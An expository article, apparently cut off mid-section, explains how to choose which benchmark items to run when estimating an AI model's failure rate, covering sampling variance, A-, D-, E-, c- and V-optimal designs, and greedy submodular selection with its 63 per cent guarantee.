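# Choosing Which Test Items to Run: Optimal Design and Greedy Selection for Estimating an AI Model's Failure Rate

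## Estimating a failure rate from part of a test pool

Benchmark evaluation measures an AI model by running it on a fixed collection of test cases and counting how many it gets wrong. A test case may be an exam question, a software bug to repair, or a red-team prompt (a request written to provoke unsafe behaviour). Running the whole collection is slow and expensive, so evaluators often run part of it and estimate the result for the whole. Optimal experimental design and greedy selection can help them choose which part to run. Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements in advance so that the estimates vary as little as possible. Greedy selection is a method of choosing measurements one at a time, adding whichever helps most at each step.

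Costs are highest for agents, models that take many steps on each task. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, took prices from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of 517 programming tasks, cost $2,270 with the most expensive of three leading models. A team tuning an agent may make dozens of passes.

### The pool, the budget and the random sample

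Call each test case an item and the full set of N items the pool. The model under test is the target model. Write yᵢ = 1 if it fails item i and yᵢ = 0 if it passes. The failure rate is the average over the pool:

F = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

The evaluator can run only k items, where k is much smaller than N, and must estimate F from those k scores. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) and *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) set up the same problem but count successes instead of failures.

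F and the formulas below apply only to these N items. *New Report*, which announced guidance on evaluation statistics from NIST, the US standards institute, in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. An evaluator who has run every item is still uncertain about accuracy on the broader set, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that set.

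The simplest method is to draw k items at random without replacement, each equally likely, and report their average score. Any item is as likely as any other to enter the sample, so the average of this estimate over all possible samples is exactly F. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Any one sample can still miss. Variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, measures by how much, and its square root is the standard error. For the sample mean, Chan (2015) gives

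Var = (σ² / k) × (N − k) / (N − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the scores across the pool. For scores of 0 and 1 it equals F(1 − F).

The first factor is the variance of an average of k independent draws. The second is the finite-pool correction, which comes from the covariance between draws. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Draws without replacement have a slightly negative covariance, because each failure drawn leaves fewer failures behind. If the evaluator draws all N items, the average cannot vary, so the N variances of σ² and the N(N − 1) covariances must sum to zero. Each covariance is therefore −σ²/(N − 1), and putting that value into the variance of an average of k draws gives the formula.

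Suppose the target model fails 5 per cent of a pool of 10,000 items and the budget is 100 items. Then σ² = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Dividing by 100 and multiplying by 9,900/9,999 gives a variance of 0.00047 and a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A sample would contain five failures on average. About three samples in four would contain three to seven, and roughly one in 170 would contain none. Cutting the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 1,600 items. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a cost of $10.04 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting. At that price, 100 items would cost about $1,000, 1,600 items about $16,000 and the whole pool about $100,000.

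The size of the pool hardly affects the standard error unless the sample is a sizeable share of the pool. A hundred items from a pool of a million would give nearly the same 2.2 points. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) states that the correction for pool size reduces the standard error by 5 per cent when the sample is a tenth of the pool and by 29 per cent when it is half.

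A language model may also pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If so, yᵢ stands for the probability of failure on item i, and the variance has a second part, the average of yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) divided by k. The correction does not shrink this part, so even running every item in the pool once leaves some error. In the worked case the standard error stays at about 2.2 points, because the variation between items and the variation between runs still add up to F(1 − F).

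In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the error of estimates from random samples on 70 real benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average absolute error was 7.4 percentage points with 2 per cent of the items, 3.2 points with 10 per cent and about 1 point with half. Most samples gave accurate estimates, but a few were much less accurate.

Their explanation turns on a habit of evaluators, who usually draw one subset and run every model on it. If the subset happens to be easy, it flatters all the models at once. Let ρ be the average correlation between two models' scores across items (correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1). If M models have equal score variance σ², the variance of their average error is

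(σ² / k) × (N − k) / (N − 1) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Adding models shrinks the last term and leaves ρ untouched. A bad draw stays bad however many models share it.

### What past results and item text can add

A uniform random sample makes no use of what the evaluator already knows about the items. The most useful knowledge is of how scores on different items move together, and the usual source is a table of reference models, which are models that someone has already run on the whole pool. In this invented example, 1 marks a failure:

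| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reference model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Reference model 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Reference model 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Target model | 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Items A and B have a covariance of 0.25, the highest possible for scores of 0 and 1. Items C and D also have a covariance of 0.25, and neither covaries with A or B.

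A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what the evaluator expects of the target model before running it. The prior from this table gives the target an even chance of failing each item, and an expected failure rate of 0.50 with a variance of 0.125. Suppose the target fails item A. The evaluator updates the prior on that result to get the posterior, in which failure on B is certain and the chance of failing C or D is still one half each. The expected failure rate rises to 0.75, and the variance falls to 0.0625. Running B next would add no information, while running C would also reveal the result for D and reduce the variance to zero. A and C are therefore a better pair to run than A and B, and the evaluator could have worked that out before running the target.

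Real tables are never this neat, and a table with few reference models can make unrelated items look alike. If each model has an even chance of failing each of two unrelated items, the items' results will match across four reference models one time in sixteen. In a pool of 10,000 such items, about three million pairs will match by chance.

Still, failures have some structure, because language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. In data from a Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In data from HELM, another benchmark suite, 97.5 per cent of pairs did. More accurate models made more similar errors.

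The text of the items is the other source. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) computes covariances from reference models when these have run the same items. Otherwise, it represents each prompt as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and assumes that similar prompts will have similar scores. Bean and colleagues had a language model rate every item on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, and used the ratings to choose a varied set of items. With 0.25 per cent of the items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, they estimated full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points.

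They avoided reference models because of the extra runs required. Scoring m target models takes km + ℓN runs, where ℓ is the number of runs per item that the evaluator must do in advance. With the earlier pool of N = 10,000 items and budget of k = 100, an evaluator who first runs ten reference models on every item uses 100,000 runs to save 9,900 on each later target. The savings exceed the initial runs only at the eleventh target. If the reference results are already public, ℓ is zero and the objection no longer applies.

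It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing items well. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with a budget of 50 items. One method drew the items at random, then used the reference models to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the 50 results. It cut the average error by 37 per cent relative to the plain sample mean. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best raised that to 42 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the covariances after the draw, and careful selection added a little. Both figures are for target models that resemble the reference models. For targets stronger than any reference model, most methods did no better than the plain mean.

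### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on item selection often advertise guarantees, and the word covers claims of quite different kinds.

Some guarantees are about search. A selection algorithm has an objective, a number it can compute for any subset, such as the posterior variance of the failure rate or another criterion from design theory. The algorithm can't check every subset, because there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 items from 10,000. With a search guarantee, the subset it returns has an objective value close to the best possible. The guarantee holds for any target model, because it doesn't depend on the target's actual scores.

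Other guarantees connect the objective to the true error. Posterior variance equals the expected squared error if the target's scores follow the prior. In the table above, the pair A and C has a posterior variance of zero, so no search could improve on it. But suppose the target fails A and passes everything else, which makes its true failure rate 0.25. The evaluator runs A and C, infers a failure on B and a pass on D, and reports 0.50, which is 25 percentage points too high, with a stated uncertainty of zero.

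The last kind is unbiasedness. For the same target, three of the six possible pairs of items contain A and have an average score of 0.50, while the other three have an average of 0. The estimate from a randomly drawn pair is therefore correct on average, at 0.25, though no single pair gives that value. The expected squared error of any estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so an unbiased estimate can easily be worse than a slightly biased one that varies less. But random drawing gives an unbiased estimate without any assumptions about the target, even if the evaluator gives some items a higher, known chance of selection and reweights the results to match.

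Random drawing also lets us bound the error of a single sample. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) gives such a bound for MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions. With 95 per cent probability, a model's score on 5,000 randomly drawn questions is within 1.54 percentage points of its score on the full benchmark. This bound holds for any model, but it requires running over a third of the benchmark.

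Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, assuming that the scores of the target and the reference models come from one shared prior. Here, "unbiased" means that an estimate based on a learned version of that prior agrees, on average, with the estimate that the true prior would give. This average is not taken over random draws of items. The theorem does not apply if the target's scores come from a different prior than the reference models' scores.

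### Estimating, ranking and finding failures

A subset that ranks models well may estimate their failure rates badly. Ranking is generally easier, and the shared errors that Ling and colleagues describe help to explain why. When two models run the same random subset, the error they share cancels from the difference between their estimates. If the models' scores have equal variances and correlation ρ, the variance of that difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of either model's own estimate. The difference is therefore estimated more precisely than either failure rate when ρ exceeds one half.

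*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a similar contrast on eight agent benchmarks. With the best selection method in each test, the rank correlation between predicted and actual orderings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. But the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold (the software that wraps the model and manages its tools).

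Ndzomga recommends running only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. This makes sense for ranking, since a task that every agent passes doesn't help tell them apart. For estimating a failure rate, it would be a serious mistake to average the scores on those tasks without correcting for the selection. In a pool where models fail 5 per cent of the time, most items are easy and the filter removes them, so the average failure rate on the remaining items would be far above 5 per cent.

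The goal of finding failures differs even more from that of estimating the rate. ProEval uses one posterior for both but chooses items by different rules. To estimate the average score, it picks the item that most reduces the variance of that average. To find failures, it looks for items where the predicted chance of failure is high or very uncertain, and has a language model write new prompts modelled on the hard ones. An evaluator who finds 40 failures in 100 such prompts has learned a good deal about how the model fails, but has not measured a failure rate of 40 per cent. The random sample of 100 in the worked case gives a fair estimate of the rate but only about five failures to study.

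## A-, D- and E-optimality, and the variance of the failure rate itself

Optimal experimental design starts from a statistical model of the scores, and the simplest such model is linear. It describes each item i by a list of p numbers, the feature vector xᵢ. The features might be codes for the item's topic, or ratings like the 16 kinds of demand that Bean and colleagues used. The target model's score on item i is then

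yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ + εᵢ

Here θ is a list of p unknown parameters that describe the target, and xᵢᵀθ is the sum of each feature times its parameter. The last term is noise with mean zero and variance σᵢ², independent across items. For scores of 0 and 1, xᵢᵀθ is the probability that the target fails item i. A linear formula can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory avoids this with an S-shaped curve, but the algebra of design is easier to follow without it.

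### What each item contributes

Running item i adds the matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ/σᵢ² to what the evaluator knows. This is a p × p table of the products of the item's features, divided by its noise variance, so noisy items count for less. The sum over the chosen set S is the information matrix:

J = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ / σᵢ², over the items i in S

The usual estimate of θ is weighted least squares, θ̂ = J⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ/σᵢ². Substituting the linear model for yᵢ gives the error θ̂ − θ = J⁻¹ Σ xᵢεᵢ/σᵢ². The noise terms are independent, so the covariance matrix of the sum Σ xᵢεᵢ/σᵢ² is Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ/σᵢ² = J. The covariance matrix of θ̂ is therefore J⁻¹JJ⁻¹ = J⁻¹.

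J has an inverse only if the chosen items' feature vectors point in p independent directions, which takes at least p items. A prior removes this restriction. If the evaluator's prior for θ has covariance matrix R, then, as Chamon and Ribeiro (2017), in *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design*, show, the error covariance of the best linear estimate is

(R⁻¹ + J)⁻¹

The prior enters the sum exactly as a batch of earlier results would. In *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) recommend this version when the budget is close to the number of parameters.

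Neither formula contains the scores, so an evaluator can compute the variance of a planned run before running any items. Mussmann (2026) points out in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* that, in this model, looking at early scores therefore doesn't help in choosing later items. This is only roughly true for pass-or-fail items. An item that fails with probability p has noise variance p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown θ, so early scores can improve the evaluator's estimate of σᵢ².

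### Shrinking the confidence ellipsoid

One set of items may estimate the first parameter well and the second badly, while another does the reverse. Design theory ranks the sets by reducing each set's J⁻¹ to a single number, and each way of doing this is named by a letter.

The confidence ellipsoid is the region around θ̂ that contains the true θ with a stated probability. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₚ of J⁻¹ are the variances of the estimate along the ellipsoid's axes, and the length of each axis is proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue.

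- A-optimality minimises the trace, tr(J⁻¹) = λ₁ + … + λₚ. This is the total variance of the parameters, and it shrinks the average squared axis.
- D-optimality minimises the determinant, det(J⁻¹) = λ₁ × … × λₚ. This shrinks the ellipsoid's volume.
- E-optimality minimises the largest eigenvalue, λₘₐₓ(J⁻¹). This shortens the longest axis.

Evaluators sometimes use D-optimality as a convenient substitute for A-optimality, and Chamon and Ribeiro explain why that can go wrong. D-optimality minimizes the ellipsoid's volume, which is a product, so halving a tiny variance reduces it as much as halving a huge one. A D-optimal design can therefore flatten an ellipsoid that is already thin without shortening its long axis. A-optimality minimizes the trace, which gives every direction the same weight. E-optimality minimizes the largest eigenvalue, which is the worst variance an opponent could cause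 by choosing, after seeing the design, which combination of parameters to estimate (with squared weights that sum to 1).

T-optimality maximises the trace of J instead of minimising the trace of its inverse. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that it is trivial to solve by taking the k items with the largest xᵢᵀxᵢ/σᵢ². But those items may all measure the same parameter and leave another completely unknown. With a single parameter, T-optimality does minimise the variance, which is then 1/J.

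### The failure rate is one weighted sum

All of these criteria measure uncertainty about θ, whereas the evaluator wants F, the failure rate on the pool. Averaging the linear model over all N items gives

F = cᵀθ, where c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

The vector c is simply the average feature vector of the pool, which the evaluator knows exactly. The estimate cᵀθ̂ has variance

Var(F̂) = cᵀJ⁻¹c

and the rule of choosing the items that minimise this number is c-optimality. In the picture of the ellipsoid, it squeezes the extent in the direction of c and lets the other directions grow as long as they like. Chamon and Ribeiro make the same point in general terms: the best experiments for estimating θ need not be the best for estimating some function of it.

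(If part of the noise is a fixed quirk of each item, F also includes the average quirk of the pool. With equal noise and 10,000 items, that average has a variance of σ²/10,000, which hardly matters beside the error from running 100.)

Work on c-optimality goes back to Elfving's *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory* (1952). He considered a model with two parameters and several sources of observations, each of which could be used any number of times. He showed that the experimenter needs only two of the sources to estimate one weighted sum of the parameters, and two or three to estimate both parameters. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959) gave practical methods for computing optimal designs, starting with those for a single coefficient. In one example, they estimated the coefficient of x³ in a cubic curve on the interval from −1 to 1. The best design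 takes a sixth of the observations at each end and a third at each of −½ and ½. Taking equal numbers at equally spaced points requires over 38 per cent more observations for the same variance. They faced a choice between optimality criteria only when they turned to estimating several coefficients at once.

An evaluator who wants one failure rate doesn't have to choose among these criteria, because cᵀJ⁻¹c is the variance of that estimate. Using this variance as the criterion also means that the chosen items don't have to determine every parameter. As *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming* (2009) explains, an unbiased linear estimate of cᵀθ exists whenever c is a linear combination of the items' feature vectors.

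### Why averaging the items' variances is different

V-optimality is easy to confuse with c-optimality, since both involve the pool. It minimises the average variance of the predictions for the separate items:

V = (1/N) Σ xⱼᵀJ⁻¹xⱼ, over all items j in the pool

The variance of the failure rate also includes the covariances between those predictions:

cᵀJ⁻¹c = (1/N²) Σ Σ xᵢᵀJ⁻¹xⱼ, over all pairs of items i and j

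Suppose a pool has two items and each prediction has an error variance of 1. V is then 1, however the two errors are related. If the errors are always equal, their average also has a variance of 1. If they are always opposite, they cancel and the average has no error.

The two numbers differ by an exact amount. Splitting each xⱼ into the pool average c and a deviation from it gives

V = cᵀJ⁻¹c + (1/N) Σ (xⱼ − c)ᵀJ⁻¹(xⱼ − c)

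The second term is uncertainty about how the items differ from one another. In a pool with half its prompts in English and half in French, one parameter might be the gap between the failure rates in the two languages. An error in estimating this gap makes one half of the pool look too hard and the other half too easy, but does not change the average failure rate. V-optimality still uses part of the budget to measure the gap.

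The same difference shows up in what a further item is worth. Running an item with features x and noise variance σ² reduces cᵀJ⁻¹c by

(average of xⱼᵀJ⁻¹x over the pool)² / (σ² + xᵀJ⁻¹x)

For V, the numerator is the average of the squared covariances instead of the square of the average covariance. An item whose prediction covaries positively with half the pool and negatively with the other half can therefore reduce V a lot but barely affect the failure rate's variance.

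*Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields* (Ma, Garnett and Schneider, 2012) derived both rules for items linked in a graph. It used V-optimality to classify individual items and a "survey" criterion, the sum of every entry in the covariance matrix, to estimate the proportion of items in a class. A failure rate is such a proportion. The paper's experiment, on a network of 1,711 computer scientists, tested only the classification rule, so it does not show how much the survey rule gains in practice. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Sampling Theory of Graph Signals* (2015) lists the survey rule as Σ-optimality.

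V-optimality is the better match when the separate predictions matter. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict a target model's results on many tasks it had never attempted. They used V-optimality to choose items from a collection of 163 tasks for 65 language models, after it did best among several design criteria in preliminary tests. After 16 items, chosen one at a time, their average error on 112 unattempted tasks was below 7 percentage points. V-optimality still doesn't match their goal exactly, because they scored the predicted average for each task, and a criterion built for that purpose would have one vector c per task.

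### Ten items from a pool of two types

An example shows how much the choice of criterion matters. In a pool of test items, 90 per cent are type 1 and 10 per cent are type 2. The unknown parameters are the failure rates of the two types, θ₁ and θ₂. A type-2 item has four times the noise variance of a type-1 item. The evaluator can run 10 items and must decide how many of each type to include.

Measure all variances in units of the type-1 noise. A type-1 item has the feature vector (1, 0) and adds 1 to the first diagonal entry of J. A type-2 item has the feature vector (0, 1) and adds 1/4 to the second. After n₁ items of type 1 and n₂ of type 2, the estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ are uncorrelated and have variances 1/n₁ and 4/n₂. The average feature vector is c = (0.9, 0.1), so

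Var(F̂) = 0.81/n₁ + 0.04/n₂

With only 11 possible splits, it is easy to find the best one for each criterion:

| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Best split (type 1 / type 2) | Variance of θ̂₁ | Variance of θ̂₂ | Variance of failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/n₁ + 4/n₂ | 3 / 7 | 0.333 | 0.571 | 0.276 |
| D | 4/(n₁n₂) | 5 / 5 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.170 |
| E | larger of 1/n₁ and 4/n₂ | 2 / 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
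| V | 0.9/n₁ + 0.4/n₂ | 6 / 4 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 0.145 |
| c | 0.81/n₁ + 0.04/n₂ | 8 / 2 | 0.125 | 2.000 | 0.121 |

A- and E-optimality put most of the budget into type 2, because those items are noisy and both criteria count the two rates equally. But type 2 is a tenth of the pool, so an error in θ̂₂ is multiplied by a tenth in the estimated failure rate, and its variance by a hundredth. D-optimality splits the budget evenly because the noise ratio multiplies the determinant by 4 whatever the split, so it doesn't affect which split is best. The c-optimal split leaves θ₂ very poorly known but gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate. To match the precision it reaches with ten items, while keeping their own proportions, the A-optimal design would need about 23 items, the D-optimal design 14 and the E-optimal design 34.

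Suppose the target fails 6.7 per cent of type-1 items and half of type-2 items, which gives noise variances of 0.0625 and 0.25 and an overall failure rate of 11 per cent. The standard error of the estimate is then 8.7 percentage points for the c-optimal split, 10.3 for D, 13.1 for A and 16.0 for E. The plain average of 10 items drawn at random has a standard error of 9.9 points, which is lower than that of the D-, A- or E-optimal split.

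Even the right criterion lowers the standard error by only about 1.2 points compared with random drawing. Most of that gain comes from knowing the pool's proportions. If the evaluator runs nine items of type 1 and one of type 2, matching those proportions, and weights the two rates accordingly, the standard error is already 9.0 points.

A prior can change the best split completely. Suppose the evaluator knows nothing about θ₁ and has only a vague expectation that θ₂ is about one half, with a standard deviation of 25 points. In the example's units, this is a prior variance of 1, which adds as much information as four type-2 items. The quantity to minimise becomes 0.81/n₁ + 0.04/(n₂ + 4), and the best split is now 10/0, with a variance of 0.091, so the evaluator runs no type-2 items. If the target would fail every type-2 item, the reported failure rate will be 5 points too low on average, and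 the evaluator won't be able to detect the error from the run's scores.

### Fractions of a budget and subsets of a pool

Classical design theory mostly works with proportions instead of choosing which items to run. Kiefer and Wolfowitz described a design by the share of observations at each point and, as a first approximation, ignored the requirement that the number of observations at each point be whole. Later work distinguishes these fractional (or approximate) designs from exact ones.

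For c-optimality, Elfving's geometric method solves the fractional problem. It divides each item's feature vector by the standard deviation of its noise, plots the resulting points and their mirror images through the origin, and draws the smallest convex shape containing them all. A line from the origin in the direction of c meets the boundary at a weighted average of a few plotted points, and the weights are the best proportions. In the two-type example, the points are (1, 0), (0, ½) and their mirror images, and the shape is a diamond. The line towards (0.9, 0.1) meets its boundary at 0.818 × (1, 0) + 0.182 × (0, ½). With a budget of 10, that means 8.18 items of type 1 and 1.82 of type 2, for a variance of 0.1210. Rounding to 8 and 2 barely increases the variance, to 0.12125.

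Rounding is harder in larger problems, mainly because of repeats. Elfving's solution puts all the weight on at most p different points, so with 16 features and a budget of 100, an evaluator might run the same 16 items about six times each. Repeats can make sense in a physical experiment, because each one has fresh noise. But a language model that answers the same way every time gives no new information on the second run. Even if its answers vary, repeating an item averages out only the variation between runs, not the effect specific to that item. A test therefore needs distinct items, so the design must be a subset of the pool.

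Finding the best subset is NP-hard for nearly every criterion, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP, which almost no computer scientist expects. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove this for D-optimality in *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection*, and *Bayesian D-Optimal Experimental Designs via Column Subset Selection* (2024) proves it for the version with a prior. *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (2025) surveys similar results, including one for the norm that E-optimality minimises. Mussmann cites a proof for A- and V-optimality.

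*On Computational Complexity of Construction of c-Optimal Linear Regression Models* (Antoch, Černý and Hladík, 2012) explains that, for c-optimality, linear programming finds the best fractional design quickly, but the exact problem is NP-complete. So unless P = NP, no fast rounding method can always turn the best fractional design into the best exact one. The paper's exact designs allow repeats, but the subset problem is at least as general because, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues observe, putting several copies of each item in the pool allows the same repeats.

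These results concern the worst case and the exact optimum, and an evaluator seldom needs either. Yang and colleagues let the weights be fractional but cap each at 1/k, so that no item counts for more than a single run. Every subset of k items is a design of this kind, with weights of 1/k and 0, so the best such design is at least as good as the best subset, and an evaluator can compare any subset with it. In the two-type example, dividing 0.1210 by 0.12125 shows that 8/2 is at least 99.8 per cent as efficient as the best subset. Yang and colleagues build their subsets by taking the items with the largest weights. In their simulations of A- and D-optimality, these subsets were at least 99.9 per cent efficient when both the pool and the subset were large.

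The algorithm of Allen-Zhu and colleagues also rounds a fractional design. The subset it returns is guaranteed in advance to have a criterion value at most 1 + 8ε times the best possible, provided that the budget is at least 5p/ε² and ε is at most one third. The theorem covers A-, D-, E- and V-optimality, and cᵀJ⁻¹c also meets its conditions, although they do not list it. The guarantee requires a large budget. With 16 features, guaranteeing a variance at most 1.8 times the best requires a budget of 8,000 items. They did not try to improve the constants, and in their experiments the algorithm worked with budgets as small as 1.2p.

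### When A, D or E is still the sensible choice

The case for c-optimality depends on knowing c, and people may disagree about what the pool should contain. If 10 per cent of the prompts in a red-team suite are about one kind of harm, someone chose that share, and a critic may think it should be 50 per cent. The c-optimal split of 8/2 is a poor basis for settling that argument afterwards, because it would give a variance of 2.0 if the pool were entirely type 2. The E-optimal split of 2/8 gives a variance of at most 0.5 for every mix, and no other split of ten items does as well.

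That much caution makes the worst-case variance higher than necessary if the dispute is narrower. Suppose everyone agrees that type 1 makes up between 50 and 90 per cent of the pool. The split with the smallest worst-case variance is then 4/6, with a variance of 0.229 at one end of the range and 0.209 at the other. None of the lettered criteria gives this split in this example. An evaluator who can specify the range of disputed weights should minimise the worst-case variance over that range.

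Another reason to depart from c-optimality is that an evaluator may need to estimate several rates from one run. A developer might publish an overall failure rate and a separate one for a rare but serious category. Each rate has its own weight vector, and a natural objective is to minimize the sum of their variances. If the evaluator in the example wants the overall rate and the type-2 rate, and cares equally about both variances, the best split moves from 8/2 to 3/7. The A-optimal split is also 3/7. A-optimality is the special case in which the wanted rates are the parameters themselves, and here the type-2 rate is so much harder to estimate that its variance dominates both sums.

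Usually, though, the parameters are less meaningful than two failure rates. Features taken from a language model's representation of a prompt have no natural units, and the A- and E-optimal designs depend on the units. Even in the example, an evaluator could describe the target by θ₁ and the difference θ₂ − θ₁. The model would make the same predictions, but the A-optimal split would change from 3/7 to 4/6. The D-optimal split would stay at 5/5, because a change of coordinates multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant. The c- and V-optimal splits would also stay the same, because their criteria are defined in terms of the items' scores, not the parameters.

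D-optimality is therefore a reasonable default for an evaluator who wants a general profile of the target, has no list of rates to report and doesn't trust the coordinates. It is a weaker choice for prediction. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compared objectives for predicting language models' benchmark scores and found that those based on determinants did worse than one based on the trace. D-optimality is popular partly because the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, which make greedy selection provably near-optimal. The trace and the largest eigenvalue do not have this property in general.

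## Greedy selection and the 63 per cent guarantee

No fast algorithm is likely to find the best subset in every case, so evaluators usually rely on greedy selection. This method never removes an item once it has been chosen, even if the choice later turns out to be poor. But for one class of objectives, the set it selects always has at least 63 per cent of the value of the best possible set.

### Diminishing returns

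Let f(S) be the value of a set S of items, with larger values better and the empty set worth nothing. The gain from adding item i to S is

Δ(i, S) = f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)

The function f is monotone if no gain is negative. It is submodular if an item's gain never increases as the set grows, which means that Δ(i, A) ≥ Δ(i, B) whenever B contains everything in A and item i is not in B.

Near-duplicate items show why this property is natural. Suppose a red-team suite has two prompts that ask for the same poison recipe in slightly different words. Either prompt is worth running on its own, but once the evaluator has run one, the other adds very little information.

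The 63 per cent guarantee doesn't cover submodular objectives that aren't monotone, such as mutual information. Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reduce uncertainty about the unselected ones. It is zero when nothing is selected and zero again when everything is, so it must decrease at some point as the selection grows. In Smola's example, two benchmarks have scores with a correlation of 0.95. Selecting one gives a mutual information of 1.16 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and adding the other brings it back to zero.

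### The algorithm and the proof

Greedy selection has four steps:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. Compute the gain of every item not yet chosen.
3. Add the item with the largest gain, breaking ties in any way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has k items.

Greedy selection can miss the best set even in tiny problems. Suppose the objective counts how many of eight topics the chosen items cover, and the budget is two items. Item A covers topics 1 to 4, item B covers topics 5 to 8, and item C covers topics 3 to 6. All three start with a gain of 4. If greedy selection breaks the tie by choosing C, the next item can add only two topics, for a total of six, whereas A and B together cover all eight.

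Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection can't do much worse than this when f is monotone and submodular. The proof here follows *A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2026). Let S* = {s₁, …, sₖ} be the best set of k items, and let Sₜ be the greedy set after t steps.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| f(S*) ≤ f(S* ∪ Sₜ) | f is monotone |
| = f(Sₜ) + Δ(s₁, Sₜ) + Δ(s₂, Sₜ ∪ {s₁}) + … + Δ(sₖ, Sₜ ∪ {s₁, …, sₖ₋₁}) | Add the items of S* to Sₜ one at a time |
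| ≤ f(Sₜ) + Δ(s₁, Sₜ) + Δ(s₂, Sₜ) + … + Δ(sₖ, Sₜ) | f is submodular, so each gain is at least as large on the smaller set |
| ≤ f(Sₜ) + k × (f(Sₜ₊₁) − f(Sₜ)) | The next greedy item has the largest gain of all |

Write dₜ = f(S*) − f(Sₜ) for the amount by which the greedy set still falls short. The last line becomes dₜ ≤ k(dₜ − dₜ₊₁), which rearranges to

dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k) dₜ

So every step closes at least a fraction 1/k of the remaining gap. The gap starts at f(S*), and after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ f(S*). Because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, this is at most f(S*)/e. Hence

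f(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − 1/e) f(S*) ≈ 0.632 f(S*)

The guarantee is a little better for small budgets. It is 75 per cent for two items, 65.1 per cent for ten and 63.4 per cent for a hundred. The bad tie-break above achieved exactly 75 per cent with two items. The same recurrence also gives a guarantee when the greedy algorithm selects more items than the set it is compared with. For example, 200 greedily selected items have at least 86 per cent of the value of the best 100.

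In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value above 1 − 1/e unless P = NP. Feige proved this in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) for a special case of the problem, choosing k sets to cover as many points as possible, as in the example with topics. He built collections in which either k disjoint sets cover every point, or any k sets overlap about as much as random sets would. Each random set of that size covers about 1/k of the points the previous ones missed, so k of them leave about 1/e of the points uncovered. An algorithm with a better guarantee could tell the two cases apart, which is NP-hard.

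Another limit on the guarantee is based on the number of computations and holds whether or not P equals NP. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied algorithms that try every starting set of q items and complete each one greedily. They showed that no algorithm with the same order of computation can have a better guarantee. With a budget of 100 items and a pool of 10,000, trying every first item raises the guarantee only from 63.4 to 63.8 per cent and takes about 10,000 times as long.

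These are worst cases, and greedy selection usually does better on real pools. On Smola's four main tables of benchmark scores, greedy facility location (an objective defined below) averaged at least 98.8 per cent of the best value for three benchmarks.

### Objectives that qualify

The logarithm of the determinant does, provided that the evaluator has a prior. With R as the prior covariance of the parameters, J as the information matrix, and normal distributions for both prior and noise, the expected information gain from a set of items is

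½ log det(I + R^½ J R^½)

The information gain equals half the logarithm of the ratio of the prior determinant to the posterior determinant. The prior is fixed, so maximising the information gain is the same as D-optimality with a prior.

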